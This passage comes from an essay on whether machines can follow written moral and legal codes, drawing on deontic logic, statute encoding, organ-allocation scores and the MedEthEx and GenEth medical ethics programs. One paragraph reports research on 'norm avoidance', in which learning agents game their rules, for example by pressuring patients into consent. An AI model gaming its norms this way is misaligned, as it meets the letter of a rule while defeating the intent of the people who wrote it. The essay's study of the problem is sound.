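These sentences are consistent, and a real hospital could face this situation. But in standard deontic logic, sentences 1 and 2 imply that the hospital ought not to send the notice, because in every ideal world there is no leak and so no notice. Sentences 3 and 4 imply that it ought to send one. The logic rules out conflicting duties, so this is a contradiction.

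A programmer could rewrite sentence 2 as "if the hospital does not leak the records, it ought not to send a notice". This removes the contradiction, but the new sentence, unlike the original, is trivially true, because classical logic counts any "if" sentence with a false condition as true.

Defeasible deontic logic handles the paradox better because its rules are instructions for drawing conclusions rather than statements that are true or false. After a leak, the rule for hospitals that have leaked applies instead of the rule for those that haven't. Horner and colleagues say this logic can also represent "compensatory obligations", which make up for a breach. So the paradox is a good reason to choose the logic carefully, but not a good objection to premise 2.

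### Exceptions with no ranking

A harder problem arises when two exceptions apply at once and the code does not rank them. In the confidentiality code above, the general ban covered the restriction expressed by the word "only". Another programmer might reasonably have written that restriction as a separate rule: if someone is in serious and imminent danger, tell nobody but that person. Suppose that a patient with a listed disease threatens to infect his wife. The disease rule requires the hospital to inform the health authority, and the new rule forbids it.

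Neither rule has priority, so the machine can prove neither a duty to report nor a ban on reporting. Its next step depends on a setting that the code does not include. It may report the patient if the designers let it do whatever it cannot prove to be forbidden, but it will not if they let it act only on proven duties.

*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a similar deadlock in a system that monitors patients' vital signs. A patient's new consent settings ruled out outdoor tracking when the system was already tracking her outdoors. Stopping would have defeated the purpose of monitoring her, and continuing would have ignored her consent. The checking tool identified the two conflicting rules, but a person still had to decide between them.

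Statutes often provide part of the ranking by stating a general rule and then its exceptions. Catala, a programming language for legislation, is built around this pattern, and *OpenExempt* (2026) notes that people have used it to encode real tax laws. But this structure shows only that the exceptions prevail over the rule, not which exception prevails when two of them conflict. A code with 20 exceptions has 190 pairs of them. Most pairs will never conflict, and software can find many of those that do, so ranking them seems manageable for a hospital or a ministry. The drafters do, however, have to make decisions that they could previously leave to whoever was on duty.

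### How much of the translation software can do

Encoding rules by hand is slow. Horner and colleagues cite anecdotal reports that an experienced coder manages four or five pages a day. They tested whether language models could translate part of an Australian consumer code for telephone companies into defeasible deontic logic. In the best-balanced set-up, which used GPT-4o with extra training, 80% of the generated rules fully matched a rule written by an expert, and the model recovered 69% of the expert's rules. The model was better at conclusions than at conditions, which contain many of the exceptions. Of the 41 rules whose conclusions matched the expert's, five had different conditions.

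In *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, Graus (2026) used GPT-5.1 to turn Dutch environmental law into the kind of program that tells citizens whether they need a permit. Even when Graus specified the inputs and outputs, the generated programs agreed with the official ones in only 51–53% of test scenarios on average. In the best of five attempts, a third of the programs matched the official version completely. One program, about wind-turbine noise, had nearly the same structure as the official one but gave the same answer only 30% of the time. Graus had switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning, and stronger models have appeared since, so current systems may do better.

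Some of the more impressive figures measure whether a model's output is valid code, not whether it gets the law right. *Closing the Loop* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4.1 translated French tax law into Catala and 88.8% of the output was syntactically valid. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) reports that nearly all of GPT-4o's translations of 13 American data-breach laws compiled, although it also found strong accuracy on most of the details it checked. *DeonticBench* (2026) uses a better test, counting a program generated from tax, airline or housing rules as a success only if it runs and gives the right answer.

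The meaning of a perfect score is also unclear. Horner and colleagues describe an experiment in which three experienced coders independently encoded the same provisions of Australian copyright law. Only about 3% of their rules had the same meaning. After the coders agreed on a vocabulary, the figure rose to between 26% and 53%. A model that disagrees with one expert's encoding might therefore agree with another's. Records of how officials and courts decided actual cases would be a more independent check, but *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) found no earlier work that tested encodings this way across successive versions of a law.

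Software can produce a useful first draft, but a person still has to check it. That checking can also improve the software already used to apply the law. *Closing the Loop* reports that work on Catala exposed a bug in the program France used to calculate family benefits.

### Closed and open lists of exceptions

These methods work best when a code's list of exceptions is closed, so that no unlisted exceptions exist. The closed-world assumption is then correct for the list, though the machine may still lack facts about the case. If the confidentiality code is closed, it forbids telling the licensing authority in the bus driver's case. If this is a bad result, the fault lies with the drafters, who can add an exception for dangerous drivers.

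A closed list can still go wrong if the machine learns by trial and error. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) studies "norm avoidance", in which a learning agent games its norms, and tests agents that can bring about the condition that switches a norm off. A machine rewarded for sharing data might learn to pester patients until they consented. This would comply with the consent rule, but not in a way the drafters would have wanted.

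Many codes also contain open-ended exceptions, and the classic example is necessity. Suppose the drafters let staff disclose information "where necessary to prevent a greater harm". This would cover the bus driver, and a programmer could add it in one line:

```
necessity:  telling y is necessary to prevent
            a greater harm                        =>  P tell(y)
```

But no database records whether one harm is greater than another. Somebody has to weigh the passengers' safety against the driver's livelihood, and against the risk that other drivers will stop telling their doctors about blackouts. Worse, a machine that treats as false anything it cannot prove will never conclude that disclosure is necessary, so the exception in its code will have no effect.

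Drafters could try to replace necessity with a longer list of exceptions. Dyoub and colleagues doubt that experts can write rules for every possible situation, and propose that their chatbot learn the missing ones from examples. In their design, a human trainer supplies the judgement by labelling each example as ethical or unethical. Calinescu and colleagues quote Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance, and say that developers still need a criterion for when a list of exceptions is long enough.

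A better option is to treat necessity as Sergot and colleagues treated good character. The machine can output that the hospital may tell the licensing authority if this is necessary to prevent a greater harm, and leave a doctor to decide whether it is. The codes-first argument therefore holds for closed lists whose entries the drafters have ranked, but it holds for necessity only where a person is available to decide. That is easier to arrange when a hospital is writing to a licensing authority than when a robot has found someone on the floor.

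## Vague and evaluative words in written codes

The danger rule in the confidentiality code applies when someone is in "serious and imminent danger". When the psychiatrist's patient said he was going to kill his former partner that night, the program could derive a duty to warn her only because somebody had already decided that the danger counted as imminent. Premise 3 of the codes-first argument is that a machine can apply such terms without general moral judgement. Most of the dispute between the argument's defenders and critics is about this premise, and whether it holds depends largely on what makes a term hard to apply.

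### Four kinds of unclear wording

A word is vague if it has borderline cases. A threat to kill someone tonight is imminent and a threat to kill her in ten years is not, but no exact number of hours separates the two. More information would not help, because a psychiatrist could know exactly when a patient plans to act and still be unsure whether to call the danger imminent.

Open texture affects even words that seem clear. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Everyone agrees that the rule keeps out cars. An ambulance is also a vehicle, but few people would think the council meant to keep one out when someone has collapsed in the park. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart considered an electric toy car and explained why drafters cannot avoid such cases. They cannot foresee every combination of facts, and their own aims are incomplete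 until an unexpected case arises. The council wanted a quiet park but had never decided how much quiet to give up for children with toy cars, so it had no intention on this point for a machine to find.

Evaluative terms are words that people apply partly by judging whether something is good or bad. Examples include "excessive" civilian harm in the laws of war and "degrading" treatment in the Nelson Mandela Rules. Such a word need not be vague. Making a prisoner crawl to his food is clearly degrading. But no physical description covers all degrading treatment and nothing else. A prisoner may undress in the same way for a doctor and for a guard who is mocking him, but only the guard's treatment is degrading.

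Finally, a code may grant discretion. Under a rule that a hospital "may" tell the licensing authority about a driver's blackouts, the wording is clear, and a machine can establish that both options are open. But the code doesn't settle which one to choose. Whoever chooses still needs decent reasons, since an official who reported only the drivers he disliked would be abusing his discretion.

### The codifiability objection

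Critics of premise 3 base their case mainly on evaluative terms, and their argument owes most to John McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979). McDowell claimed that however carefully someone wrote down her views about how to live, cases would turn up in which applying her rules mechanically struck her as wrong. He thought this need not mean she had changed her mind, because no formula could have captured her views. In a later paper he argued that someone who did not grasp the concern behind a word like "degrading" could not work out how to apply it to new cases, however many old ones they had seen.

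Purves, Jenkins and Strawser applied this argument to autonomous weapons in 2015, alongside their separate objection about acting for the right reasons. They doubted that anyone could put the true moral theory into rules that people without moral training could apply competently in any situation, and concluded that a machine that works by following rules cannot exercise moral judgement. Steele and Heinze, in *From Smart to Autonomous Weapons*, similarly argue that morality is too ambiguous for the predetermined rules that programmers would presumably use to make weapons behave ethically.

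As an objection to following written codes, the argument has four premises:

- A. Nobody can fully state correct moral judgement in rules that someone without that judgement could apply.
- B. Codes contain terms that call for moral judgement.
- C. To follow a code, a machine has to apply those terms as someone with good moral judgement would.
- D. A machine without moral judgement has only the stated rules to go on.

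If all four premises are true, a machine without moral judgement cannot follow the code. But premise A is about morality as a whole, so it could be true even if someone wrote complete rules for when a cell search is degrading. Critics therefore have to show, more or less term by term, that a particular code draws on the part of morality that rules cannot capture.

MacIntosh is willing to deny premise A outright. He writes that there are only a few candidate principles for explaining right conduct, such as respecting natural rights or maximising happiness, and that they mostly lead to the same conclusions about what people should do. He hopes for a "Theory of Moral Everything" that would unify them. This seems optimistic, because people who share a principle can still disagree about how it applies in specific situations. For example, two prison governors can both believe in human dignity and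 disagree about whether paper gowns violate it. MIT Computational Law Report's *The Legacy of Hammurabi* (2025) makes the same general point about law.

Premise D can also be doubted, because a machine might learn patterns of judgement that nobody has put into words. MacIntosh suggests exposing it to people's "unsystematised moral reflexes" and letting it copy them, which is roughly how language models now acquire norms. But the two most important replies for programmed machines accept that morality may be impossible to codify and deny premise B or premise C.

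### Limits that an authority can set

One way to deny premise B, that codes contain terms calling for moral judgement, is to remove those terms from the code. The Nelson Mandela Rules ban prolonged solitary confinement and define "prolonged" as more than 15 consecutive days. No moral fact makes 15 days tolerable and 16 cruel, but prisons need some limit, and an authority can set one. Thomas Aquinas made the same point in the thirteenth century when he held that natural law requires wrongdoers to be punished, but human lawmakers have to decide what the punishment will be. Once an authority has set the limit, a machine can apply it without having to estimate where cruelty begins.

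Defining a vague term works well as long as the definition contains no unclear terms of its own. The definition of solitary confinement, for example, covers prisoners who spend at least 22 hours a day without "meaningful human contact". Somebody still has to judge whether a guard pushing a tray through a hatch counts as meaningful contact.

Drafters also cannot always replace a general term with a precise one. The Nelson Mandela Rules keep their ban on degrading punishment alongside the 15-day limit on solitary confinement, and the ban may protect a mentally ill prisoner who is suffering badly by the third day. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) proposes that logicians write some legal texts, but only in well-defined areas where removing ambiguity is both possible and desirable. Removing it from a ban on degrading treatment would be undesirable, because a malicious officer could use a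 complete list of degrading acts to find humiliations that were still permitted.

### Law that is only "good enough"

MacIntosh's other reply denies premise C, that a machine has to apply a code's terms as a good moral judge would. He contrasts a conception of law as the literal application of unambiguous rules with one of law as an argument about how to interpret ambiguous rules and whether they apply to the case at hand. He thinks the second conception may help automation, even though it looks much worse for it than the first.

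On the second conception, as MacIntosh understands it, one reading of the facts in a hard case first strikes the judge as right, and she then looks for statutes and earlier decisions to support it. She could have found support for many other readings. If a machine chose one of the plausible readings at random and compiled an argument for it, people who did not know the choice was random might find the verdict perfectly acceptable. So a machine needs only to reach one of the verdicts that a reasonable legal system could have reached, because, as MacIntosh puts it, "good enough is all that law ever is".

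MacIntosh uses his sentencing machine to show how crude a good enough procedure can be. It might, for example, take one month off a two-year sentence for each point of the offender's remorse score. Nobody thinks morality fixes the discount at exactly one month, and three or five weeks would also do. A critic who calls the formula crude therefore has to explain what finer standard it fails to meet. MacIntosh also suggests that people may learn how detailed their own morality is from what they can get a machine to follow.

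That last suggestion is risky, because it would let designers lower the standard to whatever they had managed to build. The main argument is better, because officials do have latitude, and a critic who insists on the single best verdict is asking for more than courts deliver. But a plausible verdict can still be wrong, and it can be unfair for a court to give similar people different verdicts, even if both are plausible.

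### Right answers and like cases

Ronald Dworkin, Hart's best-known critic, denied that judges in hard cases are free to choose between equally good verdicts. One of his examples was *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 New York case in which a young man had poisoned his grandfather to inherit under his will. The statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court refused him the inheritance on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. Dworkin thought the judges were working out what the law as a whole, seen in its best light, already required, rather than making up an exception. He thought that Hercules, an imaginary judge with unlimited time and ability, could find such an answer in nearly every hard case.

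The murderer's lawyers had a plausible argument from the wording of the statute, and two of the judges accepted it. A machine that tossed a coin between the two sides would let the murderer inherit half the time. Many philosophers doubt that every hard case has a right answer, and MacIntosh could reply that even when there is one, human judges often miss it. His claim would then be that machines make no more mistakes than judges do. This is more reasonable, but it doesn't support tossing a coin, because a coin ignores the reasons that make one side's case stronger.

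Even if some cases have no right answer, courts and officials should treat like cases alike. Suppose two prisoners with similar records each ask to attend a parent's funeral, and the governor may grant leave when it is "appropriate". It could be reasonable to grant both requests or to refuse both. If a machine grants one and refuses the other at random, it treats the second prisoner unfairly, although neither decision looks wrong by itself. Dworkin imagined a legislature that compromised on abortion by making it a crime only for women born in even-numbered years. Each side would get part of what it wanted, but nobody could justify the law to a woman born in an even-numbered year.

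MacIntosh's partial answer is that a machine could record its first verdict and repeat it whenever the same case came up, which software does more consistently than people. But no two prisoners are the same in every respect, and the machine would need a way to identify which differences matter. The remorse formula has a similar problem at an earlier stage. If one interviewer gives an offender four points and another would have given him seven, their disagreement changes his time in prison by three months.

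### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

A speed limit contains no evaluative words, so different programmers should easily be able to encode it in the same way. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013). According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), their programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy. The students had two weeks to write programs that issued mock tickets, using speed limit data and readings from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius. One group had to implement "the letter of the law". A second group received a detailed written specification checked by a computer scientist and a lawyer. A third group received the same specification and heard the experimenters explain it.

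All 52 programmers worked alone, and the readings came from a single hour-long commute. Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* reports that the results ranged from no tickets to one for every reading above the limit. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) later wrote in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* that the experiment showed a typical driver could get more than 500 tickets in an hour. At most two police cars watched the same route on a given day, and often there were none.

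The students agreed on whether one number was larger than another, but they had to decide whether each reading was a separate offence or a continuous stretch of speeding counted as one. They also had to choose whether to allow a margin, as most police officers do. A margin would have been fair to the driver, because the car sometimes went over the limit on hills even with the cruise control set to it. Hartzog told Ars Technica that there is "law on the books and law on the street".

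How to count the offences in a long stretch of speeding looks like a problem of open texture more than vagueness. Legislators never had to decide this, because an officer with a radar gun takes a reading and stops the car. The question arose only when a sensor could take readings continuously. *The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems* (Merigoux, 2022) describes the general difficulty that the machine cannot reason about law, so the programmer has to make sure the program captures both the letter and the intent of the law.

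The experiment is a problem for MacIntosh, because programs that issue anywhere from none to more than 500 tickets cannot all be good enough. Hartzog and colleagues observe that few people would tolerate 500 tickets for one trip. But the experiment also gives little support to the codifiability objection, since a legislature could quickly decide that a continuous stretch of speeding is one offence and that the first five miles per hour do not count. The experimenters themselves named a careful specification and rigorous testing as ways to reduce the variation. Their results show that programmers will have to make these choices if legislators do not.

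*Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) reports a related experiment with a different task and a different law, one that does contain an evaluative term. Under American bankruptcy law, courts cancel student loans only if repaying them would impose "undue hardship" on the debtor and her dependents. Fifteen teams had up to five hours to write a program that would tell debtors whether the statute applied to them. Nine teams consisted only of computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. Most of the programs gave incorrect advice and made the law seem stricter than it is. Having a law student on the team did not solve the problem, and the participants did not notice the errors.

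Some of these errors concerned the clear part of the statute. Courts assess each debt separately, but several teams thought a fraudster could escape his other debts by taking out a student loan. One participant found a definition of "dependents" in tax law, without realising that bankruptcy law has its own. The computer scientists spent a median of seven minutes researching the law online, against 31 minutes for the law students. Escher and colleagues warn against applying their results to companies with large budgets and long timelines, and a tax software firm would presumably have caught many of these mistakes. The results still matter for small charities and weekend coding events, which produce legal software under similar conditions.

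### Thresholds, weights, precedents and deferral

Designers have four main ways to handle an unclear word, and they can combine them. The simplest is to replace the word with a fixed threshold. A hospital could treat danger as imminent if a patient threatens to act within 24 hours. Patients would know in advance what the hospital will do, and an auditor could check the machine's answer against a clock. Red-light cameras already work like this. Hartzog and colleagues note that the cameras often allow a grace period of one or two tenths of a second.

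Thresholds give arbitrary results near the line. The hospital would warn a woman whose former partner plans to kill her in 23 hours, but not if he plans to do it in 25. A patient who knows the rule can also avoid it by being careful about dates. Thresholds are therefore best for vague words where a mistake near the line does little harm. They do not help in unforeseen situations, and when a threshold replaces an evaluative word, the machine no longer answers the moral question.

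Officials with discretion cannot always rely on a threshold alone. In the British Oxygen case, a British ministry refused to pay grants on any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the ministry's policy, but only on the condition that officials listen to any applicant with something new to say. A machine that simply rejected every item under £25 would not meet that condition.

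Weighted factors let a machine take more than one consideration into account. Suppose the hospital gives three points if the patient has named a time, three if he has a weapon and two if he has been violent before, and treats danger as imminent at five points or more. A man with a gun and a violent past scores five, so the hospital warns his former partner even though he has not said when he will act. The 24-hour rule would not have classed him as an imminent danger. Staff can also see which factors produced the result and argue about them.

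Somebody has to choose the weights in a points system, and adding up the points assumes that each factor always counts in the same direction. Calmness usually makes a threat less worrying, but it may make the threat more worrying if the man has just described a detailed plan. Moral particularists, such as the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, expect reversals like this throughout ethics. Designers can add a special rule for each reversal they find, but then they are back to writing exceptions one at a time.

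American judges have tried something similar with "undue hardship". As Escher and colleagues explain, courts in two federal circuits consider the debtor's financial resources, her necessary expenses and "any other relevant facts and circumstances". A programmer could give weights to the resources and expenses, but the last phrase is meant to cover whatever nobody has listed. The other circuits use a stricter checklist, under which the debtor must show that repaying the loans would leave her below a "minimal" standard of living, that this is likely to last for much of the repayment period, and that she has tried in good faith to repay. The checklist looks more like a program, although "minimal" and "good faith" still need judgement. The same debtor could win in Boston and lose in New York. This inconsistency is hardly a reason to build more of it into software, although MacIntosh could fairly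 say that people already live with this much.

A machine can also work from precedents, comparing a new case with cases people have already decided. Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri (2022), in *Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior*, favour this for care homes because medical codes contain open-textured terms. In their example, a resident named Carla asks a robot named Hal to take insulin from another resident, Dave, and give it to her. The situation is new to Hal, so it consults its human teacher, who asks whether Dave is diabetic. From six labelled cases, the software then derives a rule that taking someone's insulin is unethical unless the robot knows the person is not diabetic.

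A nurse could read this rule, see what is wrong with it and correct it. The rule also makes the robot treat similar cases alike, but similarity depends entirely on which facts the examples include. The rule ignores whether Dave agrees to give up his insulin and whether Carla will die without it, because the examples include neither fact. A second rule, which the robot learns during the COVID-19 pandemic, makes it unethical to help a resident leave her room if she has tested positive. Taken literally, it would stop Hal from helping her out of a fire. A human judge who heard about the fire would see at once that the earlier cases were different. Dyoub and colleagues add that there are few examples to train on, so such gaps are likely to be common.

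When Hal consults its teacher, it uses deferral, handing the case to a human. Deferral brings moral judgement to the case itself, so it is the best option for evaluative terms and for discretion. Hartzog and colleagues want something similar in law enforcement. They think officials who automate one stage, such as detecting speeding, should keep people involved at another, even though people are slower. A driver who was rushing someone to hospital could then explain this to a person.

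Deferring to a person takes time and staff, and a care home at night may have neither to spare. The machine also has to identify which cases to hand over. This is feasible with vague words, because designers can program it to flag anything close to the borderline. It is much harder with open texture. An ambulance is clearly a vehicle, so a machine enforcing the rule against vehicles in the park would stop it without flagging the case for a person to decide.

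The human may also contribute less than the designers expect. Hartzog and colleagues cite research on "automation bias", the tendency to trust a computer's answer even when one suspects the computer is malfunctioning. If the hospital's program sends a psychiatrist a file marked "not imminent", she may approve it after barely reading it. Sending her the file without a recommendation would be safer but would save her less time.

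Deferral also gives up part of premise 3. If the psychiatrist decides whether the danger is imminent and the machine works out whom the hospital must warn, the machine has not applied the hardest term in the code. The machine may still be well worth having. A program can check every prisoner's days in solitary confinement every night, which no inspector has time to do, and the inspector can use the time saved to find out whether a prisoner's first three days were degrading.

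## Hospitals: clinical rules and medical ethics in software

Hospital norms range from precise to very general. The maximum daily dose of a drug is a number, and some health systems allocate organs by formula. Consent rules mix clear conditions with terms that take judgement to apply. The principles of medical ethics are so general that two good doctors can apply them to the same patient and disagree. Premise 3 of the codes-first argument is that a machine can apply a code's terms without general moral judgement. Programmers have tried to put all these kinds of norms into software, so hospitals are a good place to find out where that premise stops being true.

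### Dose limits and clinical guidelines

A healthy adult should normally take no more than four grams of paracetamol in 24 hours. A program can add up the doses on a patient's chart, including the paracetamol in a cold remedy, and warn the nurse before a tablet takes the total over the limit. This needs no moral judgement, and when such a check goes wrong, the cause is often incorrect data. If a nurse enters a child's weight in pounds and the program reads it as kilograms, it will allow more than twice the right dose of any drug that depends on weight.

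Some drugs have no such limit. In palliative care, doctors may raise a patient's morphine dose until it controls the pain without intolerable side effects, so there is no single maximum to program.

Clinical guidelines, which advise doctors on how to diagnose or treat a condition, are harder to encode than dose limits. In 1998 Vimla Patel, Edward Shortliffe and two colleagues published a study in which doctors and computer scientists at three sites translated the same guideline, on managing a brain disorder, into a format that computers could share. The computer scientists stayed close to the text, while the doctors used their knowledge of the disease to add information and structure that the guideline left implicit. Doctors and computer scientists working together produced consistent versions.

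Clinical guidelines leave out medical knowledge that their readers already have, so a program that follows a guideline literally lacks that knowledge. Because the gap is in medical knowledge rather than moral judgement, a hospital can close much of it by putting a doctor on the programming team.

### Organ allocation

Organ allocation is the strongest hospital example for the codes-first argument. Deciding who receives an organ is one of the hardest moral questions in medicine, since there are fewer organs than patients and some patients will die waiting, but a computer can rank the patients by adding up points.

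In March 2023 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the rules for transplants in the United States, introduced a composite score for lungs. Each candidate can receive up to 100 points:

| What the points are for | Maximum |
|---|---|
| Likelihood of dying soon without a transplant | 25 |
| Expected survival after a transplant | 25 |
| Blood type, height or immune profile that makes a match hard to find | 15 |
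| Being under 18 | 20 |
| Having once donated an organ while alive | 5 |
| Ease of getting the lungs to the patient | 10 |

In an example with invented scores, a 50-year-old woman who is very ill has 18 points for urgency, 12 for expected survival, 2 for her biology and 9 for living near the donor, which makes 41. A 15-year-old boy who is less ill has 8, 19, 3 and 4 points under the same headings, plus 20 for his age, which makes 54, so he comes first. If children received only 5 points for their age, he would have 39 and she would come first.

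The software only adds up the points. People made the moral judgement when they decided, after publishing a proposal and inviting comments, that being under 18 should be worth 20 points rather than 5. Anyone who thinks 20 is too many can dispute that specific number. The composite score also removed an arbitrary boundary. Before 2023, candidates within 250 nautical miles of the donor came first, so someone just outside the circle could be passed over for a much healthier patient just inside it.

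The new score initially put patients with blood type O at a disadvantage. They can receive lungs only from type O donors, but other patients can use those lungs too. When monitoring showed that type O candidates were getting fewer transplants, the network changed the blood type points within about six months.

A more serious dispute arose over kidney transplants. American adults start to earn waiting time, which counts heavily in the ranking, when they begin dialysis or when an estimate of their kidney function falls to 20 or below. Many hospitals used an equation that multiplied this estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black. If a patient who was not Black had an estimate of 18, a Black patient of the same age and sex with the same blood test result would have an estimate of 20.9 and would not yet qualify. The network banned such calculations in 2022, then required hospitals to identify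 Black candidates who would have qualified sooner and backdate their waiting time. By early 2024 more than 14,000 candidates had received additional waiting time.

The multiplier came from an equation that other researchers had fitted to patient data, not from the designers of the kidney ranking. The ranking software received it as part of the laboratory result and used it as though it were a fact. A public committee can therefore settle the ethics of a formula and still miss a choice that somebody else has built into its inputs. However, the network could work out who had lost time and how much, which would have been impossible if a panel of doctors had passed those patients over on instinct.

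People also keep some discretion. A doctor who thinks a patient's lung score understates the danger can ask a review board for an exception, and a surgeon can turn down an organ that does not suit the patient.

### Consent rules

Consent rules are less determinate. *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) describes a standard order for finding out what a patient wants. If the patient has the capacity to decide, staff normally follow her decision. If not, they look for an advance directive, a document in which she recorded her wishes while she still could. If there isn't one, a relative or court-appointed representative decides as she would have. If nobody knows what she would have wanted, staff do what is medically best for her.

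A programmer could write this order as four rules with priorities. Some of the conditions are simple too. In most countries, an advance directive is valid if the patient was an adult with full capacity when she signed it, has not revoked it and asked for nothing unlawful.

Capacity is the difficult part. By the usual criteria, a patient has it if she can communicate a choice, understand the relevant information, appreciate what will happen to her and reason about the options. A woman with early dementia may understand her operation in the morning but not in the evening. Doctors still have to judge her capable or incapable, although capacity comes in degrees, as Meier and colleagues note. Advance directives raise a similar problem, because patients often write them vaguely or do not foresee the illness they end up with. A machine can therefore follow rules to work out whose wishes count once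 somebody has assessed the patient, but it cannot assess her by following the same rules.

### The four principles and MedEthEx

The least specific norms are the four principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* in 1979. Respect for autonomy requires staff not to interfere with patients' informed decisions. Nonmaleficence requires them not to harm patients, and beneficence requires them to promote patients' welfare. Justice requires a fair distribution of health care and its burdens.

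Each principle is a prima facie duty, an idea from the philosopher W. D. Ross, meaning that it binds unless a weightier duty overrides it in the case at hand. People ought to keep their promises, for example, but may break a trivial one to prevent serious harm. Beauchamp and Childress did not rank their principles, so a programmer who wrote them as defeasible rules would have no order of priority for them.

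The computer scientist Michael Anderson, the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen tried to derive the priorities from experts' verdicts. Their 2006 program, MedEthEx, dealt with one dilemma, whether a health worker should accept an adult patient's refusal of a recommended treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. They left out justice and scored each option from −2 to +2 on the other three duties.

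Suppose a man refuses an antibiotic for an infection that will probably kill him, and he refuses because of an irrational fear of the drug. A plausible scoring would be:

| | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Accept | −2 | −2 | +1 |
| Difference | +4 | +4 | −2 |

The autonomy score for accepting his refusal is only +1 because fear makes his decision less than fully autonomous. If he had refused for long-standing religious reasons and understood that he might die, the score would be +2 and the difference would be −3.

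To choose between options, MedEthEx needs a rule for trading off the differences. It learns one through inductive logic programming, a method that looks for general rules to fit a set of examples. It starts with a rule so broad that any option counts as better than any other. It then receives cases with the experts' verdicts, along with reversed copies in which the wrong option is labelled as better. It raises the minimum differences that the rule requires until the rule no longer fits any reversed copy. If the rule also stops fitting a genuine case, MedEthEx adds another clause to cover that case.

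From four training cases, MedEthEx derived the principle that a health worker should try again if the patient's refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would cause any harm or a severe loss of benefit. By this principle, the worker should try again with the frightened man but accept the religious man's refusal. There were only 18 possible cases, and in the other 14 the principle gave the answers that the team took to be the ethicists' consensus.

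This looks like a lot to learn from four examples, but the way the rules work explains most of it. A rule that demands a minimum difference also covers every larger difference, so one verdict can settle many cases. Suppose that a refusal is either fully autonomous or not, and that harm and lost benefit each come in three grades (none, some and severe). That makes 18 combinations. If the experts would accept a fully autonomous refusal even when both harm and loss are severe, they would accept all nine of the fully autonomous ones. Three more verdicts can settle the rest:

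- Trying again when there is some harm and no lost benefit covers six cases.
- Trying again when there is severe loss but no harm covers one more.
- Accepting when there is some loss but no harm covers the last two.

The experiment is good evidence that the experts' verdicts formed an orderly pattern, but weaker evidence that a machine can learn medical ethics, because a person makes most of the ethical judgements before the program receives the scores. The Andersons define a fully autonomous decision as one that is intentional, well informed, and free of both outside pressure, such as a lack of money, and inner constraints, such as pain, the effects of medication or irrational fear. A woman who refuses surgery while in pain and on morphine, after her son has told her what it will cost, might fail several of these conditions, and the user has to judge whether she does when answering the program's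 questions.

The two options also leave out other things an experienced nurse might do, such as sending the son home, finding out whether the hospital can reduce the bill and asking the patient again the next day.

### The reminder robot and GenEth

The Andersons next put a principle of this kind into a robot. Their 2010 Scientific American article *Robot Be Good* describes how they programmed a small humanoid called Nao to bring patients their medication. A doctor first tells the robot when the patient should take the drug, how much harm missing it could do and how long that harm would take to develop. She enters the same details for the benefit the patient would lose. If the patient refuses, the robot recalculates its scores as time passes. It reminds the patient when reminding scores better than staying quiet, and it emails the doctor only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable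 benefit.

For instance, suppose missing a heart drug could do 2 points of harm after four hours. If the harm builds up evenly, the score reaches 1 after two hours. If missing a vitamin does no harm, it might never trigger an email.

As far as the Andersons knew, this was the first robot to base its actions on an ethical principle. But the doctor supplies the difficult judgements, much as an interviewer scores the offender's remorse for MacIntosh's sentencing machine. The principle had also changed since MedEthEx, which advised health workers to challenge a refusal only if it was not fully autonomous. The version in Scientific American drops this condition, even though the robot assumes its patients are competent adults. This may be reasonable, since an email to a doctor is much less intrusive than pressing someone to accept surgery. But the change shows a principle learned for one decision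 may need revising before a machine can use it for another.

Anderson and Anderson (2014) describe GenEth, a more general tool that builds a principle for any dilemma through a dialogue with an ethicist. It starts with no list of duties. The ethicist enters a case, says which option is better and names the features that matter. If she later gives a different verdict on a case whose features have exactly the same scores, GenEth reports a contradiction. She must then add a feature that distinguishes the cases, use a finer scale or change her mind. A hospital could find this useful even if it never let a machine decide anything, because using the tool forces an expert to explain why she treats two similar patients differently.

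To test GenEth, Anderson and Anderson gave five ethicists 28 questions about medication reminders, refused treatment, search and rescue, and cars that can take over from the driver. The ethicists agreed with the system in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%, and a majority agreed with it on each question. However, 60% of the questions came from cases used to train the system, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. The other four agreed in 95 of 112 answers, or 85%.

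The ethicists disagreed most about refused treatment, the dilemma that MedEthEx had started with. Anderson and Anderson thought that wording the questions to make the ethical features clearer could improve the results. It probably would, but the ethical features of real patients' cases are not spelled out in advance.

### Intuition and autonomy

In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim make two main criticisms of the Andersons' method. The first is that it relies on experts' moral intuitions, which can vary with irrelevant details of a case. They cite evidence that professional ethicists do no better than other people, though they admit that this evidence concerns how consistently ethicists act on their beliefs and doesn't directly test their intuitions. They also point out that engineers often automate a task to avoid human error, so it would be odd to copy fallible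 human intuitions into the machine.

The Andersons argue that machines should not decide cases on which ethicists disagree. Hooker and Kim reply that a machine may be unable to avoid deciding, since doing nothing is also a choice. They are right about a robot alone with a patient at night. But a hospital can often choose what happens by default, for example by having the robot call a nurse whenever it meets a disputed case. Choosing the default is still a moral decision, but staff can make it in advance.

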